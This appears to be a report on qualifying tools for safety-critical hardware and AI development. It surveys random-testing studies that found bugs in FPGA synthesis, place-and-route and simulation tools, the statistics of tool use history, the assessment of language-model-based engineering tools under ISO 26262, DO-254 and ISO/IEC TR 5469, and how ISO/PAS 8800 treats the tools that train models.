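The equivalence check relied on Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool that was also one of the five under test. Herklotz and Wickerson warn that the check could therefore miss some errors in Yosys.

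The tests took 18,000 hours of processor time. Vivado and XST came from the chip maker Xilinx, now part of AMD, and both editions of Quartus Prime from Intel.

| Tool | Random designs | Share with a wrong netlist |
|---|---|---|
| **Yosys 0.8** | 26,400 | 27.1% |
| **Yosys 0.9** | 26,400 | 2.3% |
| **Vivado 2018.2** | 47,992 | 2.4% |
| **XST 14.7** | 47,992 | 1.1% |
| **Quartus Prime 19.2** | 80,300 | 0% |
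| **Quartus Prime Lite 19.1** | 43 | 39.5% |

Many of these failures had the same cause. All 17 failures in Quartus Prime Lite, for example, came from one function that converts a value to a signed number. Herklotz and Wickerson reported 11 distinct bugs: seven that produced wrong netlists, three that caused crashes and one in a simulator they used for checking. The developers of Yosys and the simulator fixed all six bugs in their tools, most of the Yosys ones within a day. Xilinx confirmed the five bugs in Vivado but had not fixed them when the study came out.

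Some of the wrong netlists have errors similar to the hypothetical missing bit in the steering logic. Vivado ignored an instruction to use only the lowest bit of a signal, and in another case it extended a one-bit number incorrectly. Yosys kept the upper bits of a product when it should have discarded them.

High-level synthesis tools work one step earlier, translating programs in languages such as C into HDL. For *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of High-Level Synthesis Tools* (2021), Herklotz, Du and colleagues generated 6,700 random C programs and ran them through four of these tools. They simulated the resulting hardware and compared its output with that of the same program built with GCC, an ordinary C compiler. At least one tool failed on 1,191 of the programs.

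The researchers traced these failures to at least eight distinct bugs, but did not have time to investigate every failure. The developers had confirmed four of the eight and fixed one by the time of publication.

The number of programs a tool fails on is a poor measure of how many bugs it has. The tool Bambu failed on 918 programs, but after its developers fixed a single bug, only 17 still failed. Herklotz and colleagues therefore do not rank the tools by failure count.

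### Results since 2024

Later researchers have found bugs in newer versions and in other kinds of tool. In *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) start with a design that the synthesis tool translates correctly. They add or remove logic that does not affect the output, then check whether the new netlist still behaves like the old one.

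Cosgrove, Donaldson and Wickerson (*Finding and understanding bugs in FPGA place-and-route engines*, 2026) generate random netlists and compare each one before and after place and route. Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues (*Who checks the checkers?*, 2024) test equivalence checkers on pairs of designs known to be equivalent. *GI-RTL-Fuzz* (2026) describes a test of three simulators on 1,000 designs generated with the help of a language model.

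| Study | Tools tested | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Synthesis in Yosys, Vivado 2023.2 and Quartus 23.1 | 15, of which developers confirmed 9 as new |
| Cosgrove and colleagues | Place and route in Vivado 2024.2 | 2, of which AMD confirmed and fixed 1 |
| Pardalos and colleagues | Three commercial equivalence checkers | 16, of which vendors confirmed 12 |
| *GI-RTL-Fuzz* | The simulators Icarus 13.0, Verilator 5.046 and ModelSim 2020.4 | At least 13 |

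Eleven of the 15 synthesis bugs produced wrong netlists. The rest made the tool crash or hang, which is less dangerous because an engineer would notice.

The place-and-route result is new evidence, because none of the designers in the Thales study could report a proven fault in such a tool. About 3.3% of the 57,316 random netlists failed the comparison. Both bugs were in the part of place and route that simplifies the logic. The method cannot detect a wrong connection on the chip itself, so it leaves much of the tool's work untested.

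Nine of the 16 bugs in the equivalence checkers caused a false report that two designs matched. These checkers compare C-like programs with HDL, so the result applies only indirectly to a checker that compares HDL with a netlist. Every bug was triggered by a combination of two or three operations, which supports Wildmoser's advice to test pairs of constructs as well as single ones.

Two of the studies also found errors shared by separately developed tools. *A Novel HDL Code Generator for Effectively Testing FPGA Logic Synthesis Compilers* (2024) describes a wrong translation that affects both Vivado and Quartus. In the simulator tests, Icarus and Verilator both applied the wrong rule about which parts of a design may write to a variable. ModelSim's result differed, so a team that trusted the majority of the three would have accepted the wrong answer.

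### Why do engineers see so few errors?

Randomly generated designs look very different from what engineers write. The Vivado bug with the one-bit number appears only when a design compares a signed input with a negative one-bit constant, which few engineers would write and many coding rules would forbid. *Bottom-Up Generation of Verilog Designs for Testing EDA Tools* (2025) reports that earlier generators often produce constructs unlike those in human-written code. These generators also cover fewer than 40% of the rules in a Verilog grammar, so they may miss bugs that ordinary designs trigger.

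Herklotz and colleagues accept that their programs do not resemble ones written by people, but argue that realistic programs could trigger the same bugs. This is plausible, although they did not measure how often it happens.

The number of designs matters too. If a fault affects 1 design in 1,000, an engineer who completes 30 projects has a 97% chance of never encountering it, while a researcher who tests 100,000 similar designs would encounter it about 100 times. Engineers and researchers could therefore report very different experiences of the same tool even if their designs were alike.

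Engineers may also encounter a tool error without recognising it. If a netlist simulation fails, the quickest fix may be to rewrite the HDL until the simulation passes, without finding out whether the tool was at fault. Zhang and colleagues note that engineers can mistake synthesis errors for errors in their own designs.

Neither random testing nor engineers' experience shows how often a tool error gets through every check and ends up in a car or aircraft, which is the rate that matters most for safety. Random testing shows that a tool can produce a wrong netlist, but not how often real projects trigger the fault or how often their checks miss it. Engineers' experience covers real projects but leaves out the errors nobody noticed.

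Surveys of finished chips do not separate out tool errors either. In *Less than one-in-five FPGA projects avoid bug escapes*, Dempsey (2020) reports an industry survey in which only 17% of FPGA projects reached production without a significant bug. That figure covers bugs from all causes, including designers' mistakes.

### What does a clean record prove?

Both ISO 26262 and DO-254 let a project cite a tool's history, so it is worth working out what a history without failures can establish. Suppose each use of a tool fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* uses is then:

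(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate *p* at which a clean record would have a 5% chance of occurring. At any higher rate, a clean record would be less likely than that. For large *n*, the bound is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Uses without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| **5** | 45% |
| **30** | 10% |
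| **300** | 1% |
| **3,000** | 0.1% |

The steering supplier's five clean earlier projects therefore prove very little by themselves. They cannot show that the true failure rate is far below 45%, although it may be, and other evidence may give good reason to think so.

A single failure weakens the record considerably. One failure in 30 projects raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 10% to 15%. After one failure, the supplier would need about 4,700 uses instead of 3,000 to support a bound of 1 in 1,000.

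The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed every failure. If the projects' checks detect only half of the tool's errors, 30 clean projects are consistent with an error rate of up to about 19%. If the supplier doesn't know what share the checks detect, the record sets no useful limit on undetected errors, because a project with no checks would always have a clean record.

Counting synthesis runs instead of projects makes the record look better than it is. A team may run synthesis 500 times on slightly different versions of one design, but if the design contains no subtraction, none of those runs can reveal a fault in how the tool handles subtraction. The runs are not independent, so the number of different designs is a better estimate of *n*.

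### Which uses are comparable?

The steering supplier might find 30 earlier projects, but if they used six different versions of the synthesis tool, that is only about five projects per version. Whether the supplier can count all 30 together depends on how much the tool changed between versions.

Herklotz and Wickerson ran the same random designs through four versions of Vivado. The same 22 designs failed in versions 2016.1 and 2016.2. The number of failures rose to 28 in 2017.4 and 43 in 2018.2, as some designs began to work but more stopped working. A project might reasonably combine its experience with the two 2016 versions, but it could not assume that 2018.2 was as good.

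An old bug can also return. In the high-level synthesis study, some programs failed in Vivado HLS 2018.3, worked in 2019.1 and failed again in 2019.2.

A tool's record does not reliably carry over to related products either. Quartus Prime produced no wrong netlists in 80,300 tests, which gives an upper bound on its failure rate of about 1 in 27,000 for designs like those tested. Quartus Prime Lite failed on 17 of 43 tests.

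Settings can determine whether a bug appears. One bug in the high-level synthesis tool LegUp occurs only when the user switches off a particular optimisation. Timing constraints also matter. Cosgrove and colleagues explain that design tools stop optimising once a design meets its constraints, so if the steering supplier chooses a faster clock, the place-and-route tool may apply optimisations that earlier projects did not need. A new target chip could have a similar effect, and the Thales engineers reported more suspicious incidents with new chip generations.

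To judge whether such differences matter, a supplier needs to know which bugs the vendor has found and what it changed, but vendors often keep this information to themselves. Herklotz and Wickerson could trace the Yosys bugs through public reports, but for the commercial tools they could not tell whether two designs had failed for the same reason. A vendor with thousands of customers might have enough experience to support a bound of 1 in 1,000, but only if customers recognise failures and report them.

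Random testing can supply large numbers of test cases much faster than project history can. Cosgrove and colleagues tested about 20 netlists an hour on a single processor thread, so 3,000 would take roughly six days. But the resulting bound applies only to designs like those the generator produces. In one comparison, Verismith generated 100,764 designs in a week and found no bugs in Yosys 0.40. Zhang and colleagues' method, also run for a week, found a new bug in the same version.

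The steering supplier could make random tests more relevant by restricting them to the 40 constructs it permits and using its production settings. Verismith lets users choose how often many constructs appear. The tests would still not resemble a complete motor controller, but they would give the supplier far more information about version 7.1 than five old projects could.

### Does qualification reduce errors?

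It is still unclear whether qualified tools put fewer errors into products. Cosgrove and colleagues found two bugs in Vivado, which they note is certified to ISO 26262 and IEC 61508. Certification therefore does not rule out bugs, but an uncertified Vivado might have had more. Some of the random netlists may also fall outside the uses the certificate covers.

Researchers could run the same tests on qualified and unqualified tools and count the distinct bugs in each group. The result would be hard to interpret because vendors probably seek certificates for their established products, which may have fewer bugs anyway. Testing one tool before and after qualification would avoid part of this problem. Neither comparison would show how many errors reached finished chips, since that also depends on each project's checks.

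There is better evidence that testing a tool and fixing the bugs found makes it more reliable. In the Verismith study, a development version of Yosys produced wrong netlists for 14.2% of random designs just before its developers added fixes for the reported bugs. The rate was 2.3% in version 0.9, the next stable release. This is a large drop, though other improvements made in the meantime may have contributed to it.

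This supports the validation part of qualification only if somebody acts on the results. Until the vendor fixes a bug, the supplier has to rely on workarounds. For the place-and-route bug it confirmed, AMD suggested marking the affected parts of a design so that the tool does not change them.

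## Can an engineering tool that contains AI be qualified?

Engineers can work around a tool's bug only if they know what triggers it. They often can't know this for an AI-based tool, meaning an engineering tool that contains a trained model. Many recent ones use a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and writes text in response to an instruction, or prompt. Safety standards give little help with generative AI, according to *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025). Teams therefore have to assess these tools with the same questions about errors, checks and evidence that they ask of other tools.

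### What the tools do

Language models can write tests, and can write HDL from an English description. eeNews Europe's *VectorCAST 2026 adds AI-driven test creation for safety-critical software* reports that one commercial test platform now generates tests from requirements. *SafeGen* (Tan, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write assertions for a motor-control circuit. An assertion is a formal statement that should always hold, such as "after three successive disagreements, the motor is off". A conventional verification tool then searches the design for violations, and the researchers use the results to judge which hardware faults would matter most.

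Other models review what people have written. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes a tool at the chip maker NVIDIA that looks for errors, gaps and contradictions in software requirements. The tool reports problems but cannot edit the requirements.

A model can also propose settings for a conventional tool, for example to make synthesis produce a faster circuit. The synthesis tool still does the translation, and the equivalence checker and timing analyser can examine the result as usual. A poor proposal will usually produce a slow or large circuit, but it could also make the synthesis tool use an optimisation that nobody has tested. The model should therefore be limited to settings covered by the team's assessment of the synthesis tool.

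A model that writes HDL has a much more direct effect, because its output becomes the design. If it leaves the counter out of the steering logic, synthesis will translate the incomplete HDL and the equivalence checker will report a match. The table shows how the useful checks differ.

| Use of the model | What an error could do | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposing synthesis settings** | Slow the circuit, or trigger a fault in the synthesis tool | Equivalence checking and timing analysis |
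| **Writing HDL** | Insert an error | Tests against the requirements, and review |
| **Writing tests or assertions** | Hide an error | Review, and trials on deliberately faulty designs |
| **Reviewing requirements** | Miss an error | An engineer's own review, and later tests |

A generated test can look reasonable but be useless. In *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, Seres (2025) gives the example of a test for a function that converts a sensor's raw reading into a temperature. The test calls the function with a reading of 1,000, then calls it again to get the "expected" temperature. The two results agree even if the conversion is wrong. In the steering project, a team could expose such a test by deliberately removing the subtractor's top bit and checking whether the test for a gap of 520 fails.

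### What does qualification assume about a tool?

Engineers validating a synthesis tool can determine the correct result from the definition of the HDL, but a request in English has no comparable definition. The steering requirement specifies when to switch the motor off, but not whether it may come back on once the sensors agree again. Two engineers could write HDL that behaves differently, and both versions could meet the requirement. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), lists the lack of a prior specification among the problems of verifying AI.

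One remedy is to narrow the task, although a narrower task saves less work. Seres recommends independent models, each trained and verified for a specific use. The steering supplier might use a model only to flag requirements that lack a unit or a time limit. Engineers can agree in advance which requirements should be flagged and test the model against that list, as they would test a lint program. But if the model finds 97 of 100 missing units, it fails a requirement to find them all. The team then has to justify a lower target, and neither ISO 26262 nor DO-254 supplies one.

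Repeatability is another difficulty. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different HDL each time. A team that runs the model on its own computers can fix the random seed, as it would for place and route, but an online service may not offer that option. Tan and colleagues note that users cannot adjust the setting that controls randomness in reasoning models such as GPT-5.

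They therefore run the model repeatedly on the same documents. To extract the circuit's specifications, they group the answers by similarity and choose one from the most consistent group. To score how important each specification is, they take the median of several runs. Repetition helps with errors that vary between runs. If each run had an independent 20% chance of answering a yes-or-no question wrongly, the majority of five runs would be wrong about 6% of the time. Repetition would not help if the model made the same error on every run, such as turning "more than 40" into "40 or more".

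Even with a fixed seed, a slightly different prompt can produce a very different answer. Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, call this prompt brittleness. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* suggests checking that a model tolerates minor changes to the prompt. A team can try a few dozen rewordings of the steering requirement, but engineers will later write prompts that the team did not try.

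Repeatability matters less if engineers verify and save each output, such as generated HDL, because a different result from the model next time would not affect the output they have already checked. They need repeatable behaviour when they want to use earlier test results to justify trusting new output without checking it.

Qualification also covers one version of a tool, but the operator of an online model may change it at any time. The team can avoid this by running only a stored copy of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. It would also have to freeze the standard parts of the prompt, the surrounding software and the project documents that the software adds to each prompt. Seres warns that a model can lose track of key information when given too much material at once, so adding a document could change the answers even if the weights stay the same.

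As with other tools, the team must then requalify the model before using an improved version. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* asks regulators to look for a lighter process for models that have only had some extra training. However, finding out what the extra training changed is difficult. A compiler vendor can list the code it altered, but according to ISO/IEC (2024), learned parameters are often too complex for people to understand, analyse and verify. Comparing two sets of weights would therefore not show which earlier test results still hold, and the team would have to run the tests again.

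A list of known bugs is less useful for the same reason. A vendor might know that its model sometimes invents signal names but not which prompts will cause it, so the team has to check the output instead. This is easy for invented signal names, because an HDL compiler will usually reject them, but a plausible comparison that is wrong would still compile.

Di Miscio and Saracino limit the problem by dividing NVIDIA's review tool into eight steps. Five are ordinary software, such as the step that fetches requirements from a database, and a conventional bug list is enough for these. Two combine ordinary software with the language model, and only the remaining step relies mainly on the model. For that step, they classify errors by effect, as false alarms or missed defects.

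The last assumption is that test cases can represent real use. A validation suite can cover all 780 pairs of the 40 HDL constructs that the steering supplier permits, but requirements written in English have no such list. The supplier could instead validate the tool statistically by drawing tasks at random from its own projects, having engineers grade the model's answers, and calculating an upper bound on the failure rate. No failures in 3,000 tasks would support a bound of 0.1%. At ten minutes per answer, the grading would take 500 hours, and the supplier would have to repeat it for every new version.

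The result might still not be good enough. If a model gets 0.1% of its tests wrong and a project uses 2,000 of them, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 86%.

Published benchmarks are a poor substitute for this work. Otten and colleagues describe current ones as brittle, static and mostly unrelated to specific engineering tasks. Automatic grading would save time, but Di Miscio and Saracino warn that traditional metrics mis-score details that matter for safety. One metric they name, ROUGE, measures how much wording two texts share. The phrases "differ by more than 40" and "differ by 40 or more" share four of their five words but describe different circuits.

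### Check every output, or classify the tool?

Seres thinks qualifying language models under DO-330 is not currently feasible. He would let projects use them unqualified, provided they trace everything a model generates and record whether somebody has reviewed it. His company, Astra Labs, sells software for AI-assisted assurance, but the advice is still sensible. If an engineer pastes a generated test into the test bench without a label, the reviewer has no reason to suspect that its expected result came from the function under test.

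His view of DO-330 is most convincing for TQL-1 to TQL-4. At those levels, the developer has to verify the tool against its own requirements, and nobody writes requirements for a model's individual weights. At TQL-5, a team could at least run the required tests for a narrow task, though the model might well fail them.

*Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* argues that a model that writes safety-critical code would need the strictest category of qualification, because the code might contain bugs. This is true only if nobody adequately checks the code. Aviation teams already use unqualified compilers and test the compiled program, and they can do the same with a model if their tests are good enough.

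In *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026, Slotosch (2025) takes this approach much further. He proposes a toolchain for automotive software in which AI designs the architecture, writes the code and tests, and carries out reviews. He classifies every AI tool under ISO 26262 and adds conventional checks of their output, such as code coverage and static analysis, which examines code without running it. Few steps then need a person. The toolchain is modular, so a company could use a different model at each stage.

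Slotosch says the concept is mainly theoretical and lacks experience from practical implementation. The concept therefore shows how a company might argue for such a toolchain, but not whether the checks would catch enough errors.

Static analysis and code coverage would not be enough, because neither would detect that a model had left out the steering logic's counter. A test for one or two disagreements would expose the omission, but a model also writes the tests in this toolchain. If the same model writes both, the code and tests may share a misinterpretation of the requirement. Using different models might reduce this risk, though models trained on similar text could make similar mistakes.

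Conventional checks are still valuable because they are likely to fail in different ways from a language model. Qt's *Axivion for AI-Powered Workflows* advertises a static analyser that uses no AI in its analysis, and gives this as the reason it suits safety-critical work. A team can qualify such a program with ordinary test cases and apply it to any amount of generated code. The team can then rely on the program for the rules it enforces, but still needs another way to check whether the code meets its requirements.

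Slotosch co-founded Validas, which sells tool qualification. Validas' *Tool Qualification for High Risk AI Applications* is stricter than his toolchain proposal. It advises users of a TCL1 tool not to trust the tool and to manually verify everything it produces, which can cost more than qualification. This is also stricter than ISO 26262, which accepts checks by other tools. The cost of checking still matters for AI-based tools. A model can write a thousand tests in an afternoon, but that saves no time if engineers need three months to check them.

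Seres and Slotosch both rely heavily on checking the tool's output for qualification, but they disagree mainly about how much of that checking can be automated.

### What do standards bodies and regulators say?

TR 5469 covers both AI used to design and develop safety-related functions and AI inside those functions. It assigns AI used only during development to usage level B1 or B2, depending on whether the function developed with the AI can make automated decisions. Validas instead interprets B1 as AI that affects code or tests and B2 as AI that merely assists engineers. That distinction would be more useful for tools, but it does not match the wording of the ISO/IEC definitions.

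The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra verification. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. Deep learning models, including language models, are more likely to fall into Class II or III. A team would therefore have to show that its extra checks are good enough for Class II. At both B1 and B2, the example classification allows a model to learn only before use, which would exclude a tool that keeps learning from engineers' corrections.

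Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* explains that this technical report offers guidance without mandatory requirements and lays the groundwork for a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

The draft specification has three parts, with requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists Part 1 as a project that began in February 2025 and says that teams should use it together with the applicable functional safety standards. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the scope of Part 2 includes the use of AI to verify safety-related functions, which the scope of TR 5469 does not mention. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

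*AI-based Tooling*, a slide deck from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-related systems, lists "AI Tool Classification and Qualification" as an appendix to the draft. It does not describe the appendix's rules, which could change before publication. Until then, automotive teams rely on clause 11 and their assessor's judgement.

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific civil aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If an organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

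This is essentially item 3 of the DO-254 flow chart applied to AI. The word "fully" is stricter than objective CD-10, which requires only sufficient coverage. Taken literally, it would rule out relying on netlist simulation of a large design. EASA probably does not intend to set a new threshold, since the paper summarises its approach for other authorities and is not a rule. The paper still suggests that an applicant who checks only a sample of the generated tests should expect questions about the unchecked ones.

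### Can people review that much output?

Review and testing can probably catch a tool's errors in a small piece of HDL. The steering logic fits on a page or two, so two engineers could review every line. They could also test the comparison exhaustively, so that catching a wrong threshold would not depend on the review. A team could reasonably argue for TD1, whether a person or a model wrote the HDL.

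NVIDIA's review tool has to review far more material. Di Miscio and Saracino estimate that thousands of engineering documents and other work products form tens of millions of potentially contradictory pairs, and that manual review would take tens of thousands of engineering days. These figures are plausible. Five thousand items form about 12.5 million pairs. Even at half a minute per pair, which is very little time to decide whether two safety requirements conflict, one engineer would need about 13,000 eight-hour days.

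They rate the tool TI2 and TD1 and expect it to be assessed as TCL1. They justify TD1 by the tool's own safeguards, checks on its inputs and outputs, restrictions on how engineers use it, and the detection of its errors in later development activities. They also forbid using the tool as the only evidence that requirements are adequate.

That restriction is essential. If engineers do the same review as before and only add the tool's findings to it, they are as likely to catch a defect the tool misses as they were without the tool. But companies buy the tool because engineers cannot review every pair of requirements. Human review cannot detect defects in the pairs that only the tool examines, so for those pairs the TD1 rating depends on later tests. Those tests may miss a contradiction between two requirements if each test covers only one of them.

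Engineers may also review less carefully once they have the tool. Di Miscio and Saracino list automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily, and warn that missed defects can lead to complacency. Otten and colleagues add that continual use can erode engineers' knowledge of their field and their habit of questioning results. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, recognise over-reliance but also warn against rejecting useful tools without good reason.

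Official bodies have similar doubts about human supervision. EASA says that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from an automated car because it seems too cautious, without knowing that there is black ice on the road. Both concern AI in operation, so they apply only indirectly to an engineer who reviews text at a desk and has more time to think.

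Di Miscio and Saracino tune their tool to miss as few defects as possible, accepting more false alarms. They argue that an unnecessary alert does less harm than an undetected defect. This is true of a single alert, but the number of alerts also matters. If the tool wrongly flagged 0.1% of 12.5 million pairs and correctly flagged 500 real contradictions, engineers would receive about 13,000 alerts, fewer than 4% of them real. The Thales engineers only scanned a list of similar length. The NVIDIA engineers propose reducing false alarms by combining the votes of several models, among other measures, but they give no false-alarm rate.

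These warnings are expert judgements, and they do not establish what share of a model's errors engineers catch after hours of review. A team that relies on human review to justify TD1 should therefore measure its own reviewers' detection rate. It could plant known errors among the generated tests, such as a wrong threshold or an expected result copied from the function under test, and count how many the reviewers find.

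The calculation from the previous section also applies here. Reviewers who find all of 30 planted errors could still be missing up to 10% of similar ones. If the model writes 2,000 tests and 1% are wrong, a 10% miss rate would let through about two of the 20 faulty tests. The planted errors also have to resemble the model's own mistakes, and the team should spread them across the whole review, because a reviewer who finds every error in the first hundred tests may be skimming by the last hundred.

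## What do safety standards ask of the tools that train AI models?

Some cars and aircraft contain trained models, and the tools that build a model can put errors into it. These tools include programs that select and label training data, the framework that trains the model, simulators, and the converter that turns the trained model into code for a chip. They don't have to contain any AI themselves.

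Suppose a carmaker wants its cars to brake for pedestrians, using a model that finds people in images from a front camera. *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)* (Guo, 2022), a chip vendor's guide, outlines how engineers build such a model. They collect recordings and label the objects the model should recognise. They train the model on some of the images and keep the rest to test it. They then convert the model for the car's chip and check it in a simulator, on the chip and sometimes on the road.

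### How could each tool damage the detector?

The faults in this example are invented. The first is in the labelling tool. Engineers draw a box around each person and choose a category, but the tool discards every category with few examples. Wheelchair users make up 1% of the pedestrians, so the tool discards all their boxes, and the model learns to treat wheelchair users as background.

If the same tool prepared the test images, the test would not count a missed wheelchair user as an error. The only clue might be a few "false alarms" where the model had correctly found a wheelchair user. Even correct test labels might not expose the fault. If wheelchair users are about 1% of the pedestrians in the test, a model that finds 40% of them and 98% of other pedestrians still scores 97.4% overall. The team would need to calculate a separate score for wheelchair users to see the problem.

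A training framework adjusts the model's weights in many small steps. At each step it compares the model's outputs with the labels and calculates a gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It then moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose a model has a single weight, *w*, and its error is *w*<sup>2</sup>. The gradient is 2*w*, so the framework should calculate 6 when *w* is 3, but a faulty one calculates 3. Nothing crashes and the training still works, but the weight moves towards zero, where the error is smallest, in smaller steps.

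In a real model, such a fault might produce a detector that finds 96% of pedestrians instead of 97%. Testing can measure the 96%, but it can't show that a correct framework would have done better. If the requirement is 95%, the fault has arguably done no harm. A more dangerous fault would occur if the framework divided the work among eight processors and lost the results from the one that handled all the night recordings. The detector would then perform poorly at night, and a single overall score could hide this.

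Simulators can supply scenes that are too rare or dangerous to film, such as a child running out from behind a van. If the simulator draws dark clothing too brightly at night, a detector trained on those scenes learns an easier task than the real one. It would pass tests in the same simulator but fail on real night recordings.

Converters often replace precise numbers with 8-bit ones, which have only 256 possible values. If the converter spreads these values from −1 to 1, they are about 0.008 apart. A faulty converter might spread them from −32 to 32 instead. They would then be about 0.25 apart, and weights of 0.15 and 0.35 would both become 0.25. Tests of the model before conversion could not reveal this error, but tests on the chip probably would.

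A smaller numerical change is harder to notice. Suppose the original model misses 300 of 10,000 pedestrians and the converted one misses 310. If only 200 of the missed pedestrians are the same, the converted model misses 110 people the original found, even though the totals differ by only 10. The team should therefore compare the two models image by image.

### Why is a training fault harder to identify than a synthesis fault?

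The HDL text defines what a netlist should do, but nothing comparable defines the right answer for every image a camera could produce.

| Output | What a team can compare it with |
|---|---|
| **Netlist** | The HDL text |
| **Layout** | The netlist |
| **Labels** | A second person's labels for the same images |
| **Simulated images** | Real recordings of similar scenes |
| **Converted model** | The model before conversion |
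| **Trained model** | Labelled test data, which cover only a sample of situations |

Two correct training runs can produce models that disagree about some images, so such a disagreement does not prove that a tool is faulty. Correct circuit layouts can also differ, but they all implement the same netlist.

Many of the calculations inside a framework have a correct result. In the example with one weight, an engineer can check the gradient by moving *w* slightly in each direction. The error is 9.0601 at 3.01 and 8.9401 at 2.99. Dividing the difference by 0.02 gives 6, so the framework that calculated 3 is wrong. Engineers can therefore validate a framework's operations much as they validate a synthesis tool's handling of each HDL construct, although a framework that passes every such test will still produce a bad detector from bad labels.

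The model as a whole is required to reach a measured level of performance. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) derives such a requirement for a stop sign detector. From the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, Hawkins concludes that the detector must detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. The detector can miss a frame and still meet this requirement, unlike a netlist, where a single mismatch with its HDL is an error.

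Conventional measures of test coverage don't help much either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a neural network's neurons to some degree, so one test can give 100% coverage. The team instead has to measure how well its tests cover the situations the car will meet.

### What does ISO/PAS 8800 say about tools?

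The main automotive document on the subject is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary standard. Clause 15 covers confidence in the frameworks and software tools used to develop AI models, with separate subclauses on frameworks, on tools that support the AI safety lifecycle, and on principles for training and evaluating models from data.

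ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends ISO 26262 for AI in the vehicle. This is consistent with the interpretation in Validas' *ISO/PAS 8800* that the tool rules in clause 11 of ISO 26262 apply directly, so a company has to rate its labelling tools, frameworks, simulators and verification tools in the usual way.

The specification also extends ISO 21448, which covers hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough. One example is the detector that ignores wheelchair users because the labelling tool malfunctioned before training. Nothing malfunctions in the car, because the model does exactly what it learned.

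ISO considers it impossible for now to set detailed requirements for AI products and processes, because the applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. Each project has to make its own argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The specification therefore leaves at least as much to judgement as ISO 26262 does.

There is a gap in the guidance for labelling tools that use a trained model to propose the boxes. Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026) describes clause 15 as covering both traditional and AI-based tools, but ISO (2024) states that the document gives no specific guidelines for tools that use AI methods. A company could reasonably apply the general rules to such a tool, but it would have to work out its own way to test the model inside. Ansys expects ISO 22440, the draft specification discussed in the previous section, to consolidate the clause.

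### Rating the framework for a pedestrian detector

The training framework has a tool impact rating of TI2 because the weights it calculates become part of the product. Its tool error detection (TD) rating depends on how well the team tests the trained model.

In one version of the project, a separate group films new routes, which the developers never see, and labels the recordings by hand, without the developers' labelling tool. The group tests the converted model on the car's own chip. It lists the conditions and people that matter, such as night, rain, children and wheelchair users, and reports a result for each.

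The group should count encounters with different pedestrians rather than frames, because successive frames of one person are nearly identical. If the detector misses no more than eight of 300 encounters in a category, the group can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate for that category is below 5%. Twenty categories would need 6,000 encounters.

A framework fault that made the detector unsafe in any of these categories would probably show up as a poor result, so the team could argue for TD1, which puts the framework at TCL1. The weak point is that the list may be incomplete. If nobody thought to include people carrying umbrellas, a fault that mainly affected them could go undetected.

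In the other version, the team labels 1,000 images with one tool, trains a model on 500, tests it on the other 500, and reports a single score. If each test image shows one pedestrian, about five of the 500 are wheelchair users. Even if the labels are correct and the model finds all five, its true miss rate for wheelchair users could still be as high as 45%. Guo gives a framework tested on 500 images a rating of TD3, which makes it TCL3.

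Guo suggests reaching TD1 by using many more images for training and testing. Only the test images help to detect errors, and adding more helps little if they show the same streets in the same weather. The suggestion also fits poorly with Guo's earlier argument that a model is so complex that engineers can hardly judge whether it is correct, even by watching it work in an application. Guo overstates the difficulty for narrow tasks, since people can usually tell whether an image contains a pedestrian.

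To qualify a framework at TCL3, the team could cite its use history, but few users would notice a fault that made their models slightly worse. Guo warns that open-source frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch are hard to qualify because they lack quality control. This claim is too sweeping, though Guo also notes that the public source code helps users validate the frameworks.

Qualifying the framework would not restore the wheelchair users missing from the labelled data, so the labelling tool needs its own rating. Validas suggests that training tools can often be rated TCL1 if there are robust independent checks, but data and verification tools should be rated TCL3.

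The program that calculates the test scores is a verification tool, and Validas recommends testing it on edge cases such as empty sets. The detection rate for wheelchair users is the number found divided by the number present, which becomes zero divided by zero if the labelling tool has deleted them all. A program that reports this result as 100% would hide the fault that the separate score for wheelchair users should reveal.

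### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA considers it hard to predict how a model will behave on data it has never seen. It therefore thinks assurance work should shift towards the data and the learning process, as Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021) reported. Under this approach, which EASA calls learning assurance, applicants do planned, systematic work to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements and handles new and disturbed inputs.

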